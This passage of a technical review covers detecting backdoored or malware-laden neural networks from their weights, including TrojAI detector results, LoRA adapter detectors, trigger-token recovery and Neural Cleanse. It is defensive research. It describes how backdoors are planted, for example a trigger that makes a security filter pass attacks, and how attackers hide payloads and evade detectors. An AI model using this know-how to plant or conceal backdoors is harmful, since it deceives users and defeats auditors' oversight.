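| 21 | 52% | 57% | 51% | 58% |
| 20 | 49% | 53% | 55% | 50% |

This detector therefore works only when the attacker overwrites nearly all the fraction bits, which may also ruin the model. When fewer bits were overwritten, accuracy was often well below 50%, and one type of classifier fell to about 26%. This is probably because many test models had a nearly identical copy in the training data with the opposite label. These low scores don't mean that reversing the detector's predictions would make it useful.

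The classifier gave consistently good results from 18 bits upwards when it took the weights themselves as input. But Gilkarov and Dubin hid the same data throughout every attacked model in a collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that particular data. They also failed to build a detector that worked across different architectures.

Their later method did better on both points. Gilkarov and Dubin (2024), in *Model X-Ray*, turned the weights into pictures so that they could use techniques from image recognition:

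1. Split each 32-bit weight into four bytes and treat each byte as a grey pixel.
2. Arrange the pixels from each byte position into a square, and put the four squares side by side.
3. Train an image network to place pictures of clean models close together and those of attacked models further away.
4. Classify a new model by whether its picture is closer to the average clean or the average attacked one.

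Training needed at most six models, compared with about 40,000 for the earlier work. The method also worked on architectures that weren't in the training data. It consistently detected attacks that filled 25% of a model's bits (eight bits per 32-bit weight) and sometimes detected ones that filled 6% (about two bits per weight).

The 36.9 MB of malware from the EvilModel experiment would fill only 0.13% of a 32-bit large language model with 7 billion weights, about one forty-fifth of the smallest share that Gilkarov and Dubin report detecting. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can also hide data without changing any values, by storing it in the order of a matrix's rows.

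### Why hidden data needs separate code

A program hidden in the weights can't run by itself. When someone uses the model, the computer reads each weight as a number and multiplies by it, and nothing in that calculation collects the low bits or treats them as instructions. Other code has to locate the data, reassemble it and start the program.

The code that extracts the hidden malware might already be on the victim's machine or arrive with the model. Gilkarov and Dubin note that attackers can combine steganography with a serialization attack, such as a pickle that runs code on loading. The pickle needs only a short extraction routine, while the main malware stays hidden in the weights. A file scanner may catch the import that starts the routine even if it can't detect the malware itself. If the model is a safetensors file and the repository has no custom code, the extraction code would have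 to come from somewhere else.

Destroying hidden data can be easier than finding it. *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models* (Dubin, 2023) takes this approach because there are endless ways to hide the data. Setting the low bits to zero wipes anything stored only there, and the (A)iSpy result suggests the model would hardly change. Quantisation can have a similar effect. Data stored elsewhere in the weights may survive, and some attacks add error-correcting codes so a hidden program can be recovered after moderate damage.

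Cleaning a model this way would probably leave any backdoor intact, because it barely changes the model's behaviour. It also invalidates the publisher's signature, so the user should check the signature before cleaning and then record a new digest for the cleaned copy.

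## Classifiers trained to recognise backdoored weights

An outlier test requires someone to decide in advance what a suspicious weight looks like. A detector can instead learn this from examples, much as a spam filter learns from old emails, except that each example is a whole neural network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train many clean and backdoored models, ideally in the same way apart from the poisoned data.
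2. Turn each model's weights into a list of numbers, called features.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the features whether a model has a backdoor.
4. Test the classifier on models it hasn't seen.

The detector doesn't run the suspect model, and the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger. Checking a new model is usually quick. Most of the computation goes into preparing the detector, which can require training hundreds of models.

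Learning from examples is useful because intuition about backdoored weights can be wrong. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average weight norm was no better than guessing at identifying backdoored models in one set of image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. They note that larger norms might be expected, because a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the norm of each tensor separately was right for 64% of new models, so the norms did contain some information about the backdoors.

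### TrojAI's hidden test models

A team that can see the test models may adjust its detector, deliberately or not, until it does well on them. TrojAI therefore hid its test models from the teams. In most rounds, the organisers released labelled training models, which each team used to build a detector. The team then submitted its detector to a server, which ran it on the hidden models and posted the score on a public leaderboard hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. The organisers also had a separate holdout set of models.

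This is a much stronger test than most academic papers offer, but a detector can still overfit, learning accidental features of particular models, because teams can submit several versions and see which scores best. Huster and colleagues, for example, report leaderboard results for seven versions.

The first phase of TrojAI focused on detection. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. The rounds eventually included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and reinforcement-learning agents. The organisers fine-tuned most of the vision and language models from standard public ones but trained the reinforcement-learning agents from random weights. This difference mattered for some of the detectors.

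### Three ways to choose features

The team from ICSI, a computer science institute in Berkeley, calculated standard statistics on the weights, either for a whole layer or for each channel within it. According to Reese and colleagues, these statistics described the weights' spread, norms and singular values. Calculating them per channel produces more features but can pick up more local changes. The team then fed the features into a classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

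Singular values are popular in weight analysis partly because reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change them, so an attacker can't alter them by reordering neurons. The research institute SRI International wanted to find more features with this property. It built classifiers that ignore the order of the neurons by design and learn from the training models which patterns in the weights to use.

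The third approach, linear weight analysis, uses individual weights as features. The detector calculates the probability of a backdoor as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b))

Each x is one of the suspect model's weights, and training sets the a's and b. A large positive a means that a high value of that weight points towards a backdoor. A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for this formula, so Huster and colleagues reduce the number first:

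1. If all the models are fine-tunes of one base model, subtract the base model's weights.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately and keep the 25 tensors that work best on models left out of the training.
4. Calculate the AUC that each remaining weight would achieve alone, and keep the 1,000 weights furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit the formula to those 1,000 weights.

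A weight with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because it is reliably lower in backdoored models.

Subtracting the base model helps only in combination with the second step, dividing by each tensor's standard deviation. On its own, subtraction shifts every model by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether the formula can separate the two groups. Without subtraction, the standard deviation mostly reflects the base model, whereas after subtraction, dividing by it removes the overall size of the fine-tuning change and leaves the pattern. On the question-answering models of round 15, AUC was 0.97 with subtraction and 0.90 without.

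Models trained from random weights have no common base, and their neurons are in arbitrary order, so weights at the same position in two models are unrelated. Huster and colleagues therefore sort each tensor's values from smallest to largest, so they can compare, for example, the tenth-smallest value in every model. In a separate 2022 competition, sorting raised AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 on one set of image classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another.

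Sorting also discards information about position. On round 15, where the models did share a base, it reduced AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Sorting isn't always necessary for models trained from random weights, since it made little difference to the scores for TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents.

### Scores by round

The table gives the AUC that Reese and colleagues report for ICSI's statistics and that Huster and colleagues report for the standard version of their linear weight analysis. The last column gives the best result from any other team on the leaderboard when Huster and colleagues wrote their paper.

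| Round | Task | ICSI's statistics | Linear weight analysis | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
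| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

These results are impressive for methods that never run the model. Linear weight analysis also used the same procedure in every round, though it had to be retrained each time. The competing teams generally tailored their methods to the round. Reese and colleagues found that moving a technique to a new domain usually took a lot of work.

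The failure in round 13 is probably the most informative result in the table. The hidden test models in that round came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Linear weight analysis did no better than guessing. Only one team's method scored above 0.8, and it relied on trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger by running the model. ICSI's statistics scored 0.75, which is better than individual weights but still too low to be of much use. They may have done better because a broad summary of a layer is harder to overfit. Malware detection scored 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in a third, so a good score in one round doesn't always carry over to another, even within the same domain.

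A detector with a high AUC can also miss many backdoors at the low false-positive rates that a public hub would need. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would catch about 83% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 58% at 0.1%. With an AUC of 0.95, it would catch only half at 1%. Real detectors may do worse, since Reese and colleagues report that ICSI's detector was occasionally very confident and wrong.

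### How many training models a detector needs

Round 9 had 210 training models spread across nine combinations of language task and architecture. Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each combination, so each classifier had only about 23 models to train on, and many performed poorly. After the organisers released the round's test models, the team added them to the training data, which gave each classifier roughly four times as many examples. Every classifier then reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout models, and the average was 0.77.

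Chance helps explain why 23 models are too few. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network's 100 million weights vary independently and are all unrelated to the backdoor. With 12 clean and 11 backdoored models, about 150 weights would still separate the two groups perfectly by chance. The selection step would choose those weights, and they would be useless on new models. With 25 models in each group, the expected number of such weights is practically zero, although many would still come close to separating the groups.

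Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models. Few auditors could afford to train that many models of an unusual or very large architecture.

A detector can still work on unfamiliar triggers if everything else stays the same. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images with two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a faint watermark. A detector trained on one kind and tested on the other had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.0, provided they sorted the tensors. One team trained all these tiny networks on one dataset, so little besides the trigger differed between training and testing.

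### Model size and spare capacity

Reese and colleagues partly blame spare capacity for the poor performance of weight analysis on large, complex models. A small network needs most of its weights to do a difficult task, so adding a backdoor requires fairly large changes to a few of them. When a large network has an easy task, it hardly needs many of its weights, and a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread across a large number of them.

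ICSI's results fit this explanation. With the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. However, Reese and colleagues warn that other things changed with size. A larger model provides more features, so the classifier needs more training models to avoid overfitting. Some architectures may also show backdoors more clearly than others, whatever their size. Similarly, on the question-answering models of round 9, Huster and colleagues' detector did better on two simpler architectures than on the more complex RoBERTa.

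If spare capacity is the cause, organisations could make backdoors easier to find by using models no larger than a task requires, as Huster and colleagues suggest. That might be practical for a traffic-sign classifier, but much less so for a general-purpose language model, which people choose because it can do many tasks.

### Detectors for adapters

Adapters avoid some of these difficulties because the auditor doesn't have to subtract a base model and can feasibly train several hundred adapters.

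*PEFTGuard* (2024) applies a learned classifier to the adapter's weights. On adapters for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, it was 100% accurate against two of the four attacks tested on a news-classification task. For the other two, its accuracy was 98.33% when the trigger was an inserted sentence and 99.33% when it was a type of sentence structure. It was also 100% accurate on two collections of instruction-following adapters.

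Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use only 20 features. They take the four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism, which controls how information moves between tokens, and calculate five numbers from each matrix's ΔW:

- the largest singular value
- the norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few directions dominate
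- the kurtosis, which is high when a few weights changed far more than the rest

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give a share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to look more like the first case, because "produce this text when you see this trigger" is a simple rule.

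Researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The clean adapters came from eight datasets, including maths problems, code and general instructions. Each detector correctly classified all 100 adapters in a new test set, half of them clean and half backdoored.

Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is still compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. The test was also fairly easy. Every backdoored adapter, in both training and testing, used one of two triggers, the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". The main experiments applied the adapters to a single layer, whereas practitioners often train adapters on every layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also scored how well clean and backdoored adapters separated at different layers, combining several measures on a scale from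 0 to 1. The score was 0.79 at layer 21 but only 0.07 at layer 9. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and an attacker who did could presumably exploit this variation between layers.

Security companies have also started working on the problem. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before anyone deploys them.

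### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether a detector that works on one base model also works on another. The adapters turned a language model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attacks. The backdoored versions labelled a prompt harmless when it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Adding 25 poisoned training examples to 546 clean ones was enough for a 100% attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

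Lelle tried 19 statistics, and the best was simple. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, it calculates:

s = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

This is the typical size of the change to a single weight in that matrix. The detector's score is the standard deviation of s across all 196 matrices, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

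On Qwen 1.5B, this score separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-weight version of the same model, it nearly stopped working. Lelle also tried Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from a different family:

| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC, standard deviation of s | AUC, average of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
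| Llama 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On Qwen 7B, the backdoored adapter scored higher than the clean one in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs, where chance would give 38. None of the other statistics did much better. The best had an AUC of 0.697 and, with the threshold set to avoid false alarms on the four clean adapters, detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters.

The backdoors were not weaker on the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% on the smaller one.

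Lelle traces the fall in AUC to the random seed, the number that determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. On Qwen 1.5B, poisoning raised the average score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On Qwen 7B, the increase was only a quarter of the standard deviation, and the seed affected the score more than poisoning did. All the 7B adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 0.00001), while all those trained with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38, whether or not they had a backdoor.

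In Lelle's data, the statistic's score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, but it doesn't simply get worse as models get larger, because it also failed on Llama 1B, the smallest of the three models. *PEFTGuard* had an AUC of at least 0.996 against the news-classification attacks on a 7-billion-weight model, so a classifier that uses more than one summary number can sometimes detect backdoored adapters for models of that size. Lelle suggests comparing an adapter with several clean ones trained from different seeds on the same base model, or combining statistics from several kinds of matrix.

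The perfect scores are also based on very few clean adapters. Lelle set the threshold for Qwen 1.5B at the highest of the four clean scores, so none of them could raise a false alarm. If clean scores vary randomly, a fifth clean adapter would have a one in five chance of exceeding that threshold. The lowest backdoored score was only 1% above the threshold.

The evidence from Llama is even weaker. A meaningless statistic would perfectly separate three adapters from three others by chance one time in ten, counting separation in either direction, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

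### Weak backdoors and the wrong signal

In Lelle's experiments, backdoors that worked only some of the time were still detectable from the weights. Adapters with a rank (inner dimension) of 8 instead of 16 had an average attack success rate of 53% with 25 poisoned examples. Three such adapters all scored higher than three clean ones of the same rank. On Qwen 1.5B, the weight statistic also detected six partly working backdoors that Lelle's other detector, which runs the model on test prompts, missed when none of the prompts resembled the trigger.

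Some of Lelle's other figures suggest that the statistic may reflect contradictory training examples rather than the backdoor they are meant to create. Single adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had attack success rates of 0% to 2%, about the same as a clean adapter, yet all three scored above the clean range. The adapter with 10 poisoned examples even scored higher than the average adapter with 20, whose backdoor worked most of the time. If contradictory examples do raise the score, honest labelling mistakes in a dataset could raise it too.

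The two 2026 adapter papers also disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms and the largest singular value were the least informative features, and that concentration in a few directions was much more useful. Lelle found nearly the reverse and calls the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant direction "decisively rejected". That seems too strong, because in Lelle's own results the entropy of some matrices' singular values had an AUC of 0.917, with backdoored adapters slightly more concentrated.

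The difference may come from the payloads. An adapter that outputs "HACKED", the example Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give, has to make the model produce particular tokens it otherwise rarely would, and one strong direction could do this. Lelle's adapters only had to switch between two labels the model already used constantly. The papers also measured different parts of the network. Lelle's signal was strongest in the MLP matrices, which process each token separately and which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't measure.

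### Why a score may not carry over to another recipe

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups of models in its training data. In a research collection, the clean and backdoored models usually share a training recipe, with the same base model, learning rate, number of steps and software. The backdoor is therefore the main difference between the groups, and a change of only 2% or 3% in the norm of some matrices can be enough to reveal it. Models on a public hub come from thousands of recipes, and a change of recipe can easily alter the weights by much more than that.

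In Lelle's tests, the threshold that worked perfectly for adapters of rank 16 caught none of the backdoored adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. The score still separated clean from backdoored adapters at each rank, so only the threshold was wrong.

An auditor can correct for rank, because the adapter's configuration file includes it. The base model is also normally known. The learning rate, number of training steps and seed are often not recorded, and an attacker can lie about them or choose unusual values. Dividing by the overall size of ΔW removes some of the effect of the learning rate, as it did for the two false alarms in Khilar's test. There is no similarly simple correction for a different dataset or kind of payload.

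Testing on new models from the same collection can't reveal this problem, because they share the same recipe. A more realistic test would leave out a whole recipe at a time, for example by training the detector on adapters from several laboratories and testing it on adapters from another. TrojAI's round 13 was a step in this direction, and one of the programme's best weight-based detectors did no better than guessing in that round.

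## Recovering trigger words from weight changes

If a detector returns only a label, the auditor has to find the trigger another way. This usually means running the suspect model, as Microsoft's scanner does in *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026). In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Khilar instead tries to recover a word of the trigger from the weights alone. Khilar has published the code.

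### Words whose embeddings moved

Earlier methods looked for trigger words in the embedding table, which gives each token its own row of numbers. Fine-tuning changes a row mostly when its token appears in the training text. A typical trigger word is rare in ordinary text but common in poisoned data, so its row tends to change more than the rows of similarly rare words.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, turned this into a score for each word:

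score = ‖δ‖ / log(max(f, 20))

Here δ is the change in the word's row, and f is the number of times the word appears in a large collection of ordinary text. The change is divided by the logarithm of f because the rows of common words normally change more. A word that appears a million times gets the same score as one that appears 20 times if its row changes about 4.6 times as much. In a backdoored version of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, the trigger word scored 0.44 and the other words scored below 0.1.

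The signal can be much weaker than that. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, trained BERT models on film reviews, 10% of which were poisoned. The trigger's embedding rows moved about 0.1 further than those of other tokens when they trained only the embedding, but only about 0.01 further when they trained all the weights. Their defence therefore trains the embedding alone on the suspect data, which an auditor who has only the finished model cannot do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), an independent comparison of several methods, reports that ranking tokens by how far their embeddings moved did not find the trigger in any test model.

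An attacker can also leave the embedding unchanged, as many adapters do. Khilar froze it in every model, so a method that measures embedding changes would find no change for any token. Any trace of the trigger had to be in the layers after the embedding.

### How strongly ΔW acts on a token

Khilar's method measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. With the 2×2 ΔW from the section on reference models, a token that reaches the layer as (0.8, 0.6), the direction this ΔW responds to, changes the layer's output by a vector with a norm of 0.1. For a token that arrives as (1, 0), the norm is 0.08, and for (0.6, −0.8) it is zero. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular token, that token should produce an unusually large change.

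*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) had already interpreted weights in terms of vocabulary items without running the model. But a token's embedding describes it accurately only at the first layer, because each layer changes the numbers it passes on. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model and records the numbers that represent each token as it enters each layer. To avoid depending on one context, the method puts the token after each of five neutral sentence openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", and averages the results.

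For SmolLM2's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, this takes about 246,000 short runs and does not require running the suspect model. Khilar says a vocabulary of this size needs less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and an auditor can reuse the results for every fine-tune of the same base model.

If x(k) is the recorded representation of token k at some layer, its raw score there is:

r(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token

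The attention mechanism has three such matrices and the MLP has two. The method scores attention and MLP separately at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, giving ten scores for each token. To compute ΔW, it subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model instead of the base model's own weights, so some of the changes common to any fine-tuning should cancel out.

Using the representation from each layer improves the results, though by less than Khilar's main comparison suggests. On 12 development models, some of them built to avoid the early layers, Khilar reports 12 recoveries with this approach and 8 with the plain embedding. Those totals count answers such as "Protocol" for "protocol". Khilar's main tests require an exact trigger token, and by that rule the totals are 10 and 7.

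### Why the method compares scores with clean fine-tunes

A token's raw score depends mostly on the base model. Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Many tokens score highly in almost any fine-tune, so a high raw score is weak evidence that a token is a trigger.

The method corrects for this with five more clean fine-tunes. It compares them in pairs, which gives ten sets of scores without a backdoor, and calculates each token's mean and standard deviation across the ten. The suspect's score then becomes:

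z(k) = (r(k) − mean for token k) / (standard deviation for token k)

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Token | Raw score in suspect | Mean in clean pairs | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 |

"Capital" has the higher raw score, but it scores about as high in clean models. The score for "ledger" is unusual only in the suspect model. A token whose score hardly varies among the clean models could get a huge z-score by chance, so the method also sets a minimum for the standard deviation.

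In Khilar's tests on three triggers, the method recovered a trigger token in all three cases with standardisation and in none without it. The clean fine-tunes didn't need to be for the same task as the suspect model, which makes them much easier to obtain.

Standardising the scores seems to make the method reliable across different base models, though raw scores are sometimes enough. An earlier version that used raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models. It failed on all three GPT-2 models and all three Pythia models, and the standardised version succeeded on all six. Khilar's claim that the method "recovers nothing" without standardisation is therefore too strong.

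### From the scores to "ledger"

A trigger may leave a strong trace in one part of the network and none elsewhere, so the method keeps each token's highest z from the ten places. It then discards tokens that aren't made of letters or have fewer than three characters, and returns the remaining token with the highest z.

The four tokens of "Quartz ledger:" are "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The filter removes "Qu" and the colon regardless of their scores. The token "ledger" ranks first among all 49,152 tokens, so it is the method's answer. The method has no information about the phrase, its length or whether the model has a backdoor.

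Khilar says an auditor could now confirm the backdoor in minutes by trying obvious completions. "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", but if the auditor guesses that the trigger is one word followed by "ledger:", there are perhaps 50,000 English words to try. At 100 prompts a second, that takes about eight minutes. This step requires running the suspect model, preferably on an isolated machine.

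The filter also excludes some realistic triggers. It rules out "2024", the trigger in the "sleeper agents" experiment, because "2024" contains no letters. A trigger that is a topic or a writing style may not depend on any single word.

### Results on new triggers

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, wrote down the final rule, and then tested it on phrases that shared no words with the earlier ones. The method returned an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The two models have several technical differences, including how they store their weights. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because even the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

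A random guess would almost never pick one of the trigger's few tokens from such a large vocabulary, so luck can't explain this result. But the 14 models contain only six different phrases, each two words and a colon. Khilar had also used the GPT-2 phrases in experiments that influenced the choice of layers, so only the SmolLM2 results were a completely fresh test.

The tests were narrow in other ways too. Every model learned the same synthetic task with the same payload, the trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples, and the embedding was always frozen. None of these models had more than about 0.5 billion weights. Khilar calculated only raw scores, not standardised ones, for a model with 1.5 billion weights, where "protocol", a word from the trigger, ranked between 370th and 666th. Lelle's detector nearly stopped working between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so Khilar's method may not work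 on larger models.

The training data may also have made the trigger words easier to find. Each honest decoy was about as common as the trigger, and two of them, "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", contained "ledger". The model therefore saw "ledger" about three times as often as "tally" or "Basalt", which each appeared in one decoy. The method might partly be finding words that were common in the fine-tuning data and rare in the clean models' data.

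Two of Khilar's development tests suggest that this explains some of the signal. In the first, the trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth by raw score in three backdoored models. In an "honest twin", apparently trained on the same phrases without the wrong answers, it ranked 107th, which is much lower but still in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. In the second test, recovery fell from six of six to four of six when the reference model had also seen such phrases. Both incorrect guesses were words from decoys.

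*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found a similar problem with its own method, which also examines changes to the matrices that read tokens. Its control model was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored one, including those with the trigger. In three of the test cases, the trigger ranked high in the control as well, so a high rank shows that the model learned to read the phrase during fine-tuning but doesn't show that the phrase activates anything. In two other cases, the top tokens were "hate" and "whale", which came from the payload. Khilar's payload has no fixed words that could outrank the trigger, so a backdoor that always produces the same text might be a harder test.

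### Detecting a backdoor without naming the trigger

The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flags a model if the highest z of any token exceeds the highest value from a separate set of clean models. This test flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, whose scores were only 5% to 6% above the threshold.

Rescaling ΔW to allow for different learning rates removed both false alarms. In that test of 50 suspect models, every backdoored model still triggered the alarm.

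The gap between clean and backdoored models also depended on the base model. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. Backdoored Qwen models scored 1.3 to 4.5 times the Qwen threshold, which was based on a single clean model.

### Attackers who try to avoid the method

Khilar also built backdoors designed to evade the method. When the attacker avoided the layers that the method scans, it returned a trigger token for 12 of 14 models, and for 10 of 12 when the attacker took more care to hide the evasion. All the misses involved one trigger phrase, "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder" instead. A test with more phrases could therefore give a noticeably better or worse rate.

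Recovery fell to 0 of 16 models against one stronger attacker and 0 of 2 against another. The second result covers only two phrases, but Khilar repeated the test at several settings and the method failed each time. The second attacker's backdoors still had an attack success rate of 1.00 and clean accuracy was unchanged, so avoiding detection reduced neither.

The second attacker left some evidence. For "Quartz ledger:", a trigger token ranked between second and eighth, so an auditor who checked the top ten candidates would have seen it. For "Pelican dossier:", the highest-ranked trigger token fell to between 161st and 863rd. A list long enough to include it would also give an auditor more false leads to check on clean models, and Khilar hasn't measured how many.

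Any word the method returns is a useful lead for the auditor to test, but finding nothing suspicious does not clear the model, because an attacker who knows the method may have evaded it.

### A sign of the backdoor, not its location

Restoring the scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 0.97. The scores therefore reflect a change that training made alongside the backdoor, not the weights the backdoor needs to work.

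This is partly because the method reads only some of the matrices in every other layer. The backdoor also seems to be stored redundantly across layers. To remove the behaviour in three different models, Khilar had to restore 7, 9 and 15 whole layers, starting from the first. No group of four neighbouring layers was essential. The trace can remain after the backdoor stops working, as in one Qwen model for which the method still returned a trigger word.

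*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between where information appears to be and where an edit works. The study covered 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, the researchers measured how important a layer seemed to be and how well editing that layer changed the fact. If importance showed where to edit, the two measures should rise together. The correlation was −0.13 at the layer that the editing method normally uses, and near zero at most other layers.

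Comparing two models can also make existing features look new. Crosscoders learn a shared dictionary of concepts for a base model and its fine-tune. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the way researchers trained crosscoders could make a concept look unique to the fine-tune when both models had it.

Restoring weights can work when an attack directly alters the trigger word's embedding. Zhang and colleagues reset the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words to their original values and combined this with an existing removal method, which prunes some of the weights and retrains the model on clean data. Attack success fell from 100% to 9% for one attack of this kind. It stayed at 100% for a trigger word planted through ordinary data poisoning, because the rest of the network could still recognise the word and react to it.

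Giving suspicious tokens the embedding of the padding token, which fills empty positions and carries no meaning, works better against a backdoor than restoring their original embeddings. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on a backdoor with a sentence as its trigger. Attack success was 99.88% after they restored the original embeddings and about 5% after they used the padding token's embedding.

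Khilar's results follow the same pattern. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the recovered token reduced average attack success from 1.00 to 0.14 across 17 models. In a separate comparison on six models, such an edit reduced it to 0.10, while deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced it to 0.05 and left clean accuracy at 0.88. An owner can therefore block many of these backdoors without knowing the full trigger or where the backdoor is, although a model that ignores a word such as "ledger" would be less useful for accounting.

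## Running the model to search for backdoor patterns

Khilar's method can identify a word of the trigger from the weights, but confirming the backdoor still requires running the model. Other methods run the suspect model from the start, so they can try inputs and measure their effects. Trigger inversion uses those measurements to search for an input that activates a backdoor.

### Neural Cleanse

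Bolun Wang and colleagues published the best-known early version of this search, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It looks for small patches that make an image classifier assign any image to one target class. Making a clean classifier label every image a "speed limit" sign should require changing many pixels, while a patch the size of the trigger is enough for a backdoored one.

For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern:

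x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Over a set of clean images, the search minimises:

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of m)

The first term is low when the classifier f assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large masks. The optimiser can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the total, so it adjusts all the pixels at once, much as training adjusts a model's weights.

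This produces one mask per class, and Neural Cleanse looks for a class with an unusually small one. Suppose the masks for eight classes have sizes 14, 78, 82, 85, 90, 91, 95 and 99. The median is 87.5 and the MAD is 6.5, so the first class has a robust score of −7.6. Neural Cleanse flags this class because its score is below −2. The flagged mask and pattern also give the auditor an approximate copy of the trigger.

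Running a separate search for every class is slow. K-Arm, from a TrojAI team led by Purdue University, works on one class at a time and favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. Reese and colleagues report that this cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. K-Arm still returns to the other classes occasionally, because the target class can look unpromising at first. In one TrojAI model, the target class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round.

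The method also assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. An attacker who knows this can use a different kind of trigger, or make a small one harder to find. The search relies on nearly correct triggers having some effect, which guides it towards the right one. GRASP, an attack from another TrojAI team, changes how the model responds to nearly correct triggers. It got past gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

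### Triggers that nobody planted

Trigger inversion also finds natural trojans, the exploitable shortcuts that models learn without an attacker. Reese and colleagues report that in object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image, some patches have attack success rates above 50% even on clean models. The search often recovers only an approximation of a planted trigger, with a success rate of 50% to 70%, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural trojan.

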